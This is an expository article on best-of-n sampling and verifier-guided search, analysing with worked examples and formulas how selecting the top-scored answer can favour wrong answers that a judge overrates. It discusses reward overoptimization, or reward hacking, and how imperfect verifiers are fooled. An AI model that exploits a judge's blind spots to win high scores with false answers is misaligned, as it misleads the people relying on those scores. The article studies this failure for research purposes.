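# Best-of-n sampling and verifier-guided search: does selection favour convincing but false answers?

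## What is being selected, by whom, and what counts as a persuasive falsehood?

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. A program puts the same question to the model, called the base model, n times. The answers differ because the model chooses each word partly at random. A second system, called the judge, scores the n answers, and the program returns the one with the highest score.

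People use the method because the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Terminal-Bench V2 is a benchmark of command-line tasks. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that for 98.9% of these tasks, at least one attempt by some system on the leaderboard is correct. A perfect judge choosing from all those attempts would solve nearly the whole benchmark. The chance that a set of samples includes a good answer is called coverage. Real judges sometimes pick a wrong answer even when a correct one is available. The question is whether keeping the top-rated answer also favours wrong answers that look right to the judge, and how drawing more answers changes that.

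### The procedure, with an example

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write best-of-n as three lines:

1. Draw n answers to the prompt from the base model, each independently of the others.
2. Get a score from the judge for each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

In their notation, x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the answers, and the program returns the yᵢ with the largest r̂(x, yᵢ). Here r̂ is the judge's estimate of an answer's true quality, r\*(x, y), which might be whether a proof is valid or whether people would find a reply helpful. Nobody knows r\* when the program chooses an answer, so line 3 has to use r̂.

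One example is a school question: "A jacket costs £80. The shop raises the price by 25% and then takes 25% off the new price. What does the jacket cost now?" The answer is £75. Here are four candidates in the order the model wrote them, with made-up scores between 0 and 1.

| Draw | Candidate answer | Correct? | Judge's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "Up 25%, down 25%, so £80." | No | 0.35 |
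| 2 | "25% of 80 is 20, so the price goes up to £100. 25% of 100 is 25, so it comes down to £75." | Yes | 0.81 |
| 3 | "£75." | Yes | 0.52 |
| 4 | "Step 1: 25% of £80 is £20, which gives £100. Step 2: take off the same 25%, £20, which gives £80. Check: equal changes up and down cancel." | No | 0.88 |

With n = 1, the program returns the wrong answer, £80. With n = 2 or n = 3, it returns the correct answer, £75, with working shown. With n = 4, it returns £80 again, now with numbered steps and a check, because this response scores higher than both correct ones in the pool.

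### The judges, and which of them can be wrong

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, higher for preferable answers. The number can represent human preference or, in mathematics and coding, correctness; the definition in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) covers both. A judge that is supposed to assess correctness is called a verifier. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built an early one in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They trained a base model on about 7,500 school word problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict the label. At test time they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the second model ranked highest, which helped about as much as making the base model 30 times larger.

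"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer, even through faulty reasoning, so the verifier learned to approve of some bad reasoning. The paper also reports that a verifier much smaller than the base model still worked remarkably well, and suggests that it may often have relied on "relatively coarse heuristics". If so, a wrong solution only has to satisfy those heuristics to score well.

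Process reward models are meant to look more closely. They score the reasoning after each step, where Cobbe and colleagues trained only on the outcome. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to mark individual steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 such labels. Their model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the score of the whole solution is the product. Four steps at 0.98 and one at 0.2 multiply out to about 0.18, so one step that looks bad sinks a solution. In the jacket example a good process reward model would catch the second step of candidate 4. If it misses that step, the tidy steps around it keep the product high. (A program can also consult such a model while the reasoning is still under way and continue only the best-rated partial solutions, which is verifier-guided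 search.)

A language model can judge candidates without special training if it is prompted to grade each one, compare them in pairs, or pick one from a list. The grades tend to be coarse. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports that ordinary judges of this kind often give complex solutions identical scores. When a right answer and a wrong one tie, the choice between them is left to chance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that an answer's position, its length, and whether the judge wrote it also affect the verdict.

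For code, the verifier is often a set of unit tests, small programs that run the candidate on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. Code can pass them all and still fail on an input they don't cover. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on two sets of programming tasks. They took solutions that passed the original tests and ran them through a much larger hidden suite. A solution that passes the original tests but fails the hidden ones is a false positive, an incorrect output that the verifier accepts.

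Every judge above except the proof checker can pass a wrong answer. A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a formal proof follows, and any proof it accepts is valid, though the formal statement may not capture the question that somebody wanted answered. It may reject a sound proof or run out of time on one, but as Stroebl and colleagues point out, this kind of error does little harm, because one can draw more samples until a proof passes. For most questions that people put to language models, no proof checker exists.

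### Ranking candidates versus accepting them

Best-of-n compares the candidates and keeps the one ranked highest. A program can also have the judge accept or reject each candidate separately, then submit one that passed. Stroebl and colleagues insist on this distinction, though they concede that people use "verifier" for both and that the boundary can be unclear. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives separate formulas for the two methods.

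In the jacket example, accepting answers above a threshold and choosing the highest-scoring answer can give very different results. If the judge accepts anything that scores above 0.5, candidates 2, 3 and 4 pass, and a random pick among them is right two times out of three. Ranking the same four candidates by the same scores always selects candidate 4, which is wrong. A stricter threshold doesn't help here, because at 0.85 only candidate 4 passes.

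Ranking also always returns an answer, even if all n candidates are hopeless, whereas an accept-or-reject system may return nothing. An accept-or-reject system with a fixed threshold applies the same threshold however many candidates there are, but in a ranking the winner must outscore all the others, so the score needed to win rises with n.

Working systems combine choosing among candidates with accepting or rejecting each one. For the "high compute" results in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (May 2025), the company sampled several parallel attempts at each software problem, discarded patches that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised Claude Opus 4's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software-engineering problems, from 72.5% to 79.4%. Cursor, a coding tool, has offered its ordinary users something similar since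 version 2.2. When several agents have worked on the same problem in parallel, it evaluates all the solutions and recommends one, with a comment explaining the choice. Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia relies more on accepting or rejecting individual solutions. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes a natural-language verifier that passes a candidate solution, sends it for small repairs, or sends the agent back to start again.

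When agents act over many turns, selection can apply to whole attempts or single actions. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model generate four or eight possible actions at every turn and a more capable model select which to carry out. Accuracy on terminal tasks rose by 5 to 10%. They regard this as closer to a thought experiment than a practical method for now, because of the computing it requires. Iyengar calls the general practice of sampling many solutions and keeping one "now a standard way" to raise accuracy.

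### What makes a falsehood persuasive

From here on, a "persuasive falsehood" means an incorrect output that the judge rates at least as highly as correct ones. Candidate 4 is one, but Candidate 1, which gives the same wrong price, is not, because its score of 0.35 is lower than that of either correct answer. If the judge only accepts or rejects, every false positive is a persuasive falsehood, since it gets the same verdict as a correct answer.

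The idea goes back at least to Lightman and colleagues, who deliberately searched for such outputs. Human labelling is expensive, and a process reward model learns little from labels on solutions with obvious mistakes, so they generated many solutions per problem and showed the labellers mainly "convincing wrong-answer solutions". A solution was "convincing" if their current best process reward model rated it highly, and "wrong-answer" if its final answer was incorrect. The reward model must have scored at least one step incorrectly in every such solution. This method is roughly best-of-n restricted to wrong answers, used to find and correct the reward model's errors. Ordinary best-of-n also selects highly rated solutions, but it doesn't correct those errors.

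Their definition judges a solution by its final answer, and they admit that this occasionally misgrades one. A solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning is graded as correct, so most counts of persuasive falsehoods in mathematics are somewhat too low if bad reasoning should also count as false.

Some wrong results come from a failure of coverage, where no candidate is correct, rather than from a persuasive falsehood. Iyengar splits the chance of success into two factors: the probability that at least one candidate is correct, and the probability that the judge picks a correct candidate when there is one. If the base model had written four wrong answers to the jacket question, any judge would have returned a wrong price.

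Selection can favour convincing but false answers even when the model does not aim to mislead. The base model can write its answers with no information about the judge, and ranking alone will then pick out those that score well because of features unrelated to correctness, such as formatting, as Yu, Wu and Block explain in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

### Three separate claims

People who worry about selection by an imperfect judge tend to run together three claims:

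- (a) As n grows, the judge's score for the returned answer rises faster than the answer's chance of being correct.
- (b) Beyond some n, the returned answer is correct less often than it was at a smaller n.
- (c) Among wrong answers, the ones that selection returns are the more convincing.

Half of (a) follows from arithmetic. Adding another answer to a set can't lower the highest score in it, so the average winning score rises or stays level as n grows, whatever the quality of the judge. The share of winning answers that are correct can fall. Testing whether the score rises "faster" than accuracy requires a common scale. The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained outputs a probability of being correct, so one can compare its average score for the returned answers directly with the share that are right. Many reward models output numbers on an arbitrary scale, so one can only plot score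 and accuracy side by side and see whether they diverge.

Claim (b) is stronger, and testing it requires measurement. Yu and colleagues ran best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school word problems collected by Cobbe and colleagues. A small Llama model wrote the answers, and an open-source reward model scored them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% at n = 512. When true quality stalls or falls like this while the score still rises, it is usually called overoptimization, or reward hacking.

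Claim (c) is nearly empty if "convincing" means convincing to the same judge that did the selecting, because a wrong answer that is selected has, ties aside, outscored every other wrong answer to that question. The claim has more content if it means that a second judge, either another model or a person, would also find the winning wrong answer harder to reject than the losing ones. Iyengar reports that, on a set of 500 competition-mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. So much of what gets a wrong answer past one judge seems to get it past others too. This result doesn't show whether the same is true of people, but separate experiments on debate and consultancy test human judges by having models argue for answers in front of a judge who knows less.

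Claims (a) and (c) can both be true while accuracy improves. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and a judge gives each answer a score meant as a probability. At n = 1, the system gets 600 right with an average score of 0.60. At n = 16, it gets 750 right with an average score of 0.95. Accuracy has risen by 15 points and the average score by 35, so (a) holds and (b) doesn't. Suppose also that the average score of the wrong answers rises from 0.40 across 400 errors to 0.92 across 250. Users who accept every answer are better off, but those who relied on low scores to decide which answers to double-check have lost most of that warning, as (c) describes.

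Accuracy also doesn't have to fall eventually as n grows. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe four possible curves: accuracy rises throughout, dips and then recovers, rises and then falls, or falls from the start. The early direction depends on whether a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, and the later direction depends on whether correct or wrong answers get the very highest scores. A judge that usually scores correct answers above wrong ones can therefore still make best-of-n less accurate at large n.

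## Why does taking the highest-scored answer also select the judge's mistakes?

A judge can give an answer a high score because the answer is good or because the judge overrates it. Picking the highest score favours both. To separate them, write each score as a sum:

score = quality + error

The judge's error on an answer is r̂ − r\* in the notation of Huang and colleagues, and it is positive when the judge overrates the answer. Even if the judge's errors average zero for answers of any given quality and are independent across candidates, its error on the highest-scored answer is positive on average.

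If the quality of candidate 1 and the scores of all its rivals are fixed, candidate 1 wins only when the error in its score exceeds the gap between its quality and the best rival's score. Errors above that threshold have a higher average than errors in general, which average zero. The same reasoning applies to every other candidate, so whichever one wins, its expected error is above zero, unless the errors are too small ever to change the result.

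In the simplest case, n answers are equally good, and a separate coin toss decides whether the judge scores each one a point too high or a point too low. The highest-scored answer has an error of +1 unless every error is −1, so its average error is 1 − 2/2ⁿ. That is 0 for one answer, 0.5 for two and 0.875 for four. Adding more answers therefore raises the average winning score without improving the quality of the answer selected.

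### How much of the gain is real

Answers usually do differ in quality, so the winner deserves part of its high score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the split for a simple model in which quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If one measures both gains from the average single draw, then

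expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. If quality has variance 1 and error has variance 3, a quarter of any gain in score is real. The best of 4 answers then scores about 2.1 points above average and is about 0.5 points better than average. For the best of 100 the figures are 5.0 and 1.25, and for the best of 1,000 they are 6.5 and 1.6.

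The fraction is the same at every n. Noise of this kind therefore slows improvement but never reverses it. As n grows, the winner's score overstates its quality by more, but its quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues drew the same conclusion, yet in their experiments quality eventually fell while the score kept rising. They reasoned that either the errors violated the model's assumptions or some other process was at work.

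### Reliability at the top of the judge's range

When answers are simply right or wrong, a more general rule holds, and it needs no normal distributions. Draw n answers independently and assume that no two scores tie. Suppose candidate 1 scores s. It wins if all the others score below s, and whether they do has nothing to do with whether candidate 1 is correct. So once its score is known, the fact that it won adds no further information:

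P(correct | wins with score s) = P(correct | score s)

The right-hand side is the judge's reliability at s, meaning the share of correct answers among all the answers scoring s that the base model might write to this question. The accuracy of best-of-n is this reliability averaged over the winning scores. As n grows, the winning scores concentrate near the top of the judge's range, so its reliability at middling scores matters less and less, and accuracy approaches its reliability at the very top.

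Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write this average as an integral over ranks. Let u be an answer's rank among everything the base model might write, from 0 for the lowest-scored to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the reliability at that rank. Then

accuracy at n = ∫ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is the weight on each rank. At n = 1 every rank counts equally. At n = 64 the winner comes from the top 1% of answers almost half the time. The formula uses only ranks, so rescaling the scores changes nothing if their order stays the same. Gui and colleagues also prove that the curve of accuracy against n can't have more turns than Q has. If reliability rises with score across the judge's whole range, drawing more answers never lowers accuracy.

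Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, reach the same limit by comparing how correct and wrong answers score. Let p be the share of the base model's answers that are correct, and let L be how many times more likely a correct answer is than a wrong one to score at the very top of the range. As n grows, accuracy approaches pL / (pL + 1 − p). With p = 40% and L = 3, it levels off at 67%. With L = 1 it returns to 40%, the same as picking an answer at random, and with L = 0 it falls to zero.

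The rule still holds when scores tie, as long as the program breaks ties at random. If the judge grades out of ten, then as n grows, accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among those that score ten.

### Two judges that look alike

Suppose that 40% of the base model's answers are correct, and that two judges both give correct answers scores that follow N(1, 1), a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. For wrong answers, the first judge's scores follow N(0, 1), and the second's follow N(0, 1.5²), which has the same mean but a wider spread.

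In ordinary tests these judges look much the same. The equal-spread judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one 76% of the time, the wide-spread judge 71% of the time. With n = 2 they reach accuracies of 52% and 50%. The difference is in their reliability at high scores:

| Score | Reliability, wrong answers N(0, 1) | Reliability, wrong answers N(0, 1.5²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29% | 38% |
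| 1 | 52% | 56% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | 96% | 28% |
| 5 | 98% | 8% |

When correct and wrong answers have equally spread scores, a correct answer is e^(s − 0.5) times as likely as a wrong one to score s. This ratio grows without limit as s rises, so accuracy approaches 100%. When wrong answers' scores are more widely spread, the ratio is 1.5 · e^(−0.28s² + s − 0.5), which falls towards zero for large s because of the squared term. The chance that an answer is correct then peaks at about 60%, near a score of 1.8, and declines at higher scores. At n = 100, the equal-spread judge picks a correct answer about 90% of the time, while the wide-spread judge does so only a little over a third of the time, which is worse than picking an answer at random.

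Yano and colleagues estimate where the trouble starts. The highest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Setting this equal for correct and wrong answers gives a crossover at

n\* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

For the wide-spread judge, n\* is e², or about 7. This is a rough guide to the scale of the best n, not its exact value. It is also extremely sensitive to the spread. If the wrong answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1.5, n\* would be about 270,000, which is more samples than almost anyone would draw.

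Some evidence that real judges resemble the wide-spread one comes from Yano and colleagues, who used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a base model. Correct answers had the higher average score, but wrong answers often had the larger variance. They read this as a sign that overoptimization may be frequent. But very low scores for hopeless answers also raise the variance, so a judge can show a large variance among wrong answers without overrating any of them.

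Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt, and checked whether the four top-scored answers were correct more often than the average answer. They were in 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task set, and the six exceptions all came from one set of programming tasks. This is better evidence than the variances because it tests the top-scored answers directly, but 32 answers per prompt are too few to detect a fault confined to one answer in a thousand.

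### When the size of the error matters more than the quality

The shape of the error distribution can also limit accuracy. If an answer's score is its quality (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) plus an error independent of quality, then an answer that scores s is either correct with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s. The probability that it is correct depends on how much rarer an error of s is than an error of s − 1.

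With normally distributed errors, the probability of an error falls by a larger factor with each extra unit of size. A very high score is therefore much more likely to come from a correct answer, and accuracy approaches 100% as scores rise. With a Laplace distribution, the probability falls by the same factor for each unit. If that factor is e (about 2.7) and 40% of answers are correct, accuracy is 64% at every score above 1, and drawing more samples cannot raise it further. With a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme errors are far more common, and an error of 101 is almost as likely as an error of 100. A score of 101 then means the error is huge but is almost no evidence of quality, so accuracy falls back toward 40%. Gui and colleagues prove all three limits for any quality measure with a maximum and a minimum.

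Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for quality with no upper limit. Selecting for ever higher scores raises quality without limit if the error is independent of quality and has a light enough tail, but quality returns to the base model's average if the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not. They examined two open-source reward models and found that the scores were broadly consistent with light tails.

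That finding offers limited reassurance, because Kwa and colleagues concede that error and quality are probably not independent in practice, and every distribution in the two-judge comparison above has light tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, report that such dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both quality and error are light-tailed. But in a model by Gui and colleagues, selection can end up worse than random choice if errors are normally distributed but largest on bad answers. In one of their simulations where quality clearly peaked and then fell, the judge still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

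In simulations up to n = 512, how soon this showed depended on how heavy the tails of the errors were. Very heavy tails produced a clear peak and decline every time. Slightly heavy tails produced none, although in theory they too must eventually lead to a return to the average.

### One wrong answer in a thousand

Even if the judge rarely overrates a wrong answer, picking the highest-scored answer can make accuracy worse when n is large. Suppose 40% of the base model's answers are correct and score 1, 59.9% are wrong and score 0, and 0.1% are wrong but score 2.

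Best-of-n returns a correct answer when the pool contains no answer that scores 2 and at least one that scores 1. The chance of drawing no 2s is 0.999ⁿ. The chance of drawing nothing but 0s is 0.599ⁿ, and those pools have to come off the total. So

accuracy = 0.999ⁿ − 0.599ⁿ

The last column below gives the accuracy of a judge without the fault, which scores every wrong answer 0.

| n | Accuracy | Average winning score | Accuracy without the fault |
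| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 0.40 | 40% |
| 4 | 87% | 0.88 | 87% |
| 12 | 98.6% | 1.01 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 90% | 1.10 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.63 | 100% |

Drawing more answers helps up to n = 12, because the main risk is that the pool contains no correct answer. After that, the pool almost always contains one, and each further draw mostly adds another chance of an answer that scores 2, the top score. Answers with that score are never correct, so accuracy tends to zero as n grows, even though the average winning score keeps rising. From n = 916 onwards, best-of-n does worse than a single draw.

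This judge does very well by the usual measures. It scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right, and someone who checked it on 300 random answers would have a 74% chance of finding no mistakes. Huang and colleagues use the same kind of case, where answers that the base model seldom writes get wrongly high scores, to prove that best-of-n can get worse as n grows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a similar problem in training, where a reward model that is accurate on average can still fail because optimisation concentrates on the answers it most overrates.

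Testing at small n doesn't do much to reveal a judge's faults either. At n = 4, the faulty judge and the faultless one differ in accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points. Gui and colleagues prove in general that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of answers can change accuracy by at most n × δ, so it stays hard to detect until n approaches 1/δ. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any judge whose accuracy levels off below 100%, there are other judges whose accuracy matches it as closely as one likes up to any chosen n, then goes to 0% or to 100% as n grows further.

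### Goodhart's law

These effects are cases of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In his December 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant argued that the law covers at least four mechanisms. Two of these can arise from selection alone, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* as follows.

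- **Regressional Goodhart**: selecting on a measure also selects on the difference between the measure and the goal. The coin-toss judge is an example, and so is the model with independent normal errors. No imperfect measure avoids it.
- **Extremal Goodhart**: at extreme values of the measure, its relation to the goal is different from the relation that people observed at ordinary values. In the one-in-a-thousand example, a higher score is better news up to 1 and very bad news at 2.

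(The other two mechanisms involve somebody intervening to change the measure, or an agent with different goals exploiting it. Plain best-of-n needs neither.)

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal Goodhart can arise. A measure may be a simplification that fits ordinary cases and fails elsewhere, or the world may work differently in the extreme region, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Gao and colleagues give an example of the first. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn that longer is better without limit. They expect extremal Goodhart to be the main reason quality fell in their experiments, but they did not test this interpretation, and errors that are larger on bad answers could produce a similar curve.

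*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional form the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects for it. In the normal model, this means shrinking each score towards the average by the fraction in the formula. This corrects the estimate of the winner's quality, but the same answer still wins because shrinking every score by the same fraction leaves their order unchanged. The correction changes the choice only if one knows that the judge is noisier on some answers than on others. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, according to *Embedded Agency*, because behaviour changes sharply as selection gets stronger.

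In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish two versions of Goodhart's law by their outcome. Optimising the measure further is useless for the goal under the weak version and harmful to it under the strong version. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal.

### When the top scores go to persuasive errors

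None of this yet shows that the winning errors are persuasive. The coin-toss judge also overrates answers, but nothing about those answers is convincing. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) treats a process reward model's score as the sum of true value, bias and noise. The bias is a fixed function of the text, and similar texts may share it, while the noise is random.

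If quality, bias and noise are independent and normal, the winner's gain in score divides among them in proportion to their variances. With variances of 1, 2 and 1, a gain of 4 points consists of 1 point of quality, 2 of bias and 1 of noise. Averaging four independent readings of each answer would cut the noise variance to a quarter. At the same n, the winner would then have about 11% more quality and about 11% more bias, and bias would make up a larger share of the judge's remaining error.

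But a biased judge can still rank a correct answer first. If it adds the same bonus to every candidate's score, the ranking doesn't change. Even when it favours particular features, such as numbered steps, the harm can disappear as more answers are drawn, provided correct answers have those features as often as wrong ones. In the jacket example, candidate 4 won with numbered steps and a false check. With enough draws, a correct answer with numbered steps and a sound check will turn up, receive the same bonus, and win on quality.

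Persuasive errors can take the top scores at large n only if the judge's bias raises the scores of some wrong answers more than it can raise those of correct answers, by enough to offset the points the judge gives for correctness. That could happen where a common misconception is easier to argue smoothly than the truth, or where the judge can't follow the correct reasoning and marks it down. The base model must also write such wrong answers often enough for them to appear among n samples.

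Scoring the winning answer again can show whether the judge overrated it because of noise or bias. A score inflated by noise will tend to fall the second time, while one inflated by bias will stay high. Many reward models always give the same text the same score, so testing them requires rewording the answer or using a different judge. Using a different judge is more informative, because only bias that both judges share will still inflate the score.

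## How does accuracy change as the number of samples grows?

A false answer that the judge overrates can be selected only if the base model writes it, and drawing more samples makes rare answers more likely to appear. So it helps to know how far a given n moves the output away from what the base model usually writes, which researchers measure with the KL divergence. They divide each returned answer's probability under selection by its probability under the base model, then average the natural logarithms of these ratios over the returned answers. A result of zero nats means that selection changes nothing. A rule that always returned a random answer from the better half of the base model's answers would score log 2, or about 0.7 nats.

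### How far best-of-n moves the output

For best-of-n the formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

As the previous section showed, best-of-n multiplies the frequency of an answer of rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1)·log u. The winner's log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the factor averages log n − (n − 1)/n over winning answers.

| n | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
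| 4 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

For large n, the KL divergence between the best-of-n output distribution and the model's original distribution is close to log n − 1, so each doubling of n adds about 0.7 nats. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 takes sixty times the computing but adds less divergence than the first 1,000 samples did.

The formula assumes that the base model almost never writes the same answer twice. Otherwise it overstates the distance, so *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives it as an upper limit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares it with exact values for models that choose among 10 to 10,000 equally likely answers. With ten such answers, the true KL can't exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, however many samples one draws, while the formula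 gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. A model that answers the jacket question with only a price also has few likely answers, so the formula overstates its distance too.

A bigger limitation is that the KL formula depends only on n. At n = 1,000 it gives 5.9 nats whether the judge is excellent or ranks answers alphabetically. KL is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues also trained models against their judges by reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, and this produced far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. They point out that a change in the text unrelated to the score adds KL without making the answer better or worse.

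KL is an average, so it also doesn't show how much selection can favour one particular answer. Best-of-n can only return an answer that is in the pool, so it can make any answer at most n times as frequent as it is in the base model. If the base model makes a particular mistake once in a million samples, best-of-n with n = 1,000 will return it at most once in a thousand runs.

### A reward model in place of people

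In 2022, Gao and colleagues wanted to plot true quality against KL, but paying people to compare enough answers was too expensive. Instead of people, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and called its scores "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Each proxy then selected answers in best-of-n, and the gold model scored the selected answers.

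They set the base model's average score to zero and rescaled the proxies to match the gold model's preferences, so one can compare the two gains directly. The proxy's score kept rising with n. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, and it followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

R is the gain in gold score over the base model. The constant α sets how fast selection helps at first, and β sets how fast that benefit declines. The slope of the curve, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/2β, where quality peaks at a gain of α²/4β. The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and therefore four times the KL.

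With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| n | d | Gain in gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

On a curve like this one, best-of-n overoptimizes, but slowly, because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Using seven times the best n would lose 5% of the gain, and losing all of it would take about 24 million samples.

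Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it by running best-of-n up to n = 60,000. The gold scores came out as predicted, so the formula holds beyond the data used to choose it, at least in their setting. They found no equally good formula for the proxy's own score.

Larger proxies did better. As the proxies grew, α and β changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and β fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

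A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with. But the gold scores of both models peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend, but if the pattern holds more widely, using a stronger base model neither reduces over-optimisation against a weak judge nor makes it start sooner.

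The "gold" scores in this experiment measure preference, not truth. They came from a 6-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences, so a false answer that the model scored highly counted as good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out one source of overoptimization, the difference between what labellers choose and what they want, as when a labeller picks an answer that only appears to do what was asked. The experiment therefore supports claims (a) and (b) for preference rather than correctness, and its curves could look the same whether the selected answers were true or false.

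Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, replaced the gold model with the answer key. They had 14 publicly available judges choose among up to 1,024 solutions to each of 500 high-school mathematics problems, and found that the formula of Gao and colleagues still fitted. They then measured each judge's gap, which is the area between its score curve and the accuracy curve as a fraction of the area under the accuracy curve. The gap predicted accuracy at n = 64 well, with larger gaps going with lower accuracy. A gap above zero proves little by itself, because any two different curves have some area between them.

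With the number of samples fixed at n = 64, the choice of judge changed accuracy by about 30 points. One base model scored 26.2% with the worst judge and 56.2% with the best, and another scored 26.6% and 55.0%.

### A bound on the loss

A curve fitted to results from one judge can't rule out worse results with another. Huang and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on regret, which is how far the expected true quality of the returned answer falls short of that of some better way of answering, called the comparator. The bound depends on n and two other quantities.

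The judge's mean squared error, ε², is the average of (r̂ − r\*)² over answers sampled from the base model. The coverage coefficient, C, is the ratio of the comparator's probability of giving an answer to the base model's, averaged over the comparator's answers. A large C means poor coverage. If each answer is either right or wrong and the comparator is the base model restricted to its correct answers, C is 1 divided by the share of the base model's answers that are correct. For example, C is 2.5 when 40% are correct and 100 when 1% are.

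Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

regret ≤ C/n + √(n·ε²)

The first term covers the risk that the pool contains nothing good, and it shrinks as n grows. The second covers the judge's errors. Selection can make any answer at most n times as frequent as it is in ordinary sampling, so the judge's average squared error on the selected answer is at most n times its average on ordinary answers, or n·ε². The average size of the error is therefore at most √n·ε.

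The two terms balance when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), and the regret at that point is about (C·ε²)^(1/3). If the judge's typical error ε is a thousand times smaller, the terms therefore balance at a hundred times as many samples.

The judge from the previous section gave one answer in a thousand a score of 2 when it deserved 0, so ε² is 0.001 × 4 = 0.004. With C = 2.5, the formula gives a best n of about 12. Accuracy did peak there, but the formula leaves out constants, so such close agreement is partly luck. At n = 100, the bound's second term alone is 0.63, while the judge's actual accuracy was only 10 points short of perfect. The bound is much larger because it must hold for the worst arrangement of errors, in which the judge's entire error falls on roughly one answer in n.

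Huang and colleagues prove that, for any small ε and any n above a modest minimum, best-of-n loses about √(n·ε²) on some problem, so a better proof could not remove the second term. They also prove that, for every n, best-of-n loses at least about ε^(2/3) on some problem. The best possible method loses about √(C·ε²). With ε = 0.001 and good coverage, best-of-n loses about 0.01 and the best possible method loses about 0.001. Pessimistic selection, which marks down answers whose scores look unreliable, can close this gap.

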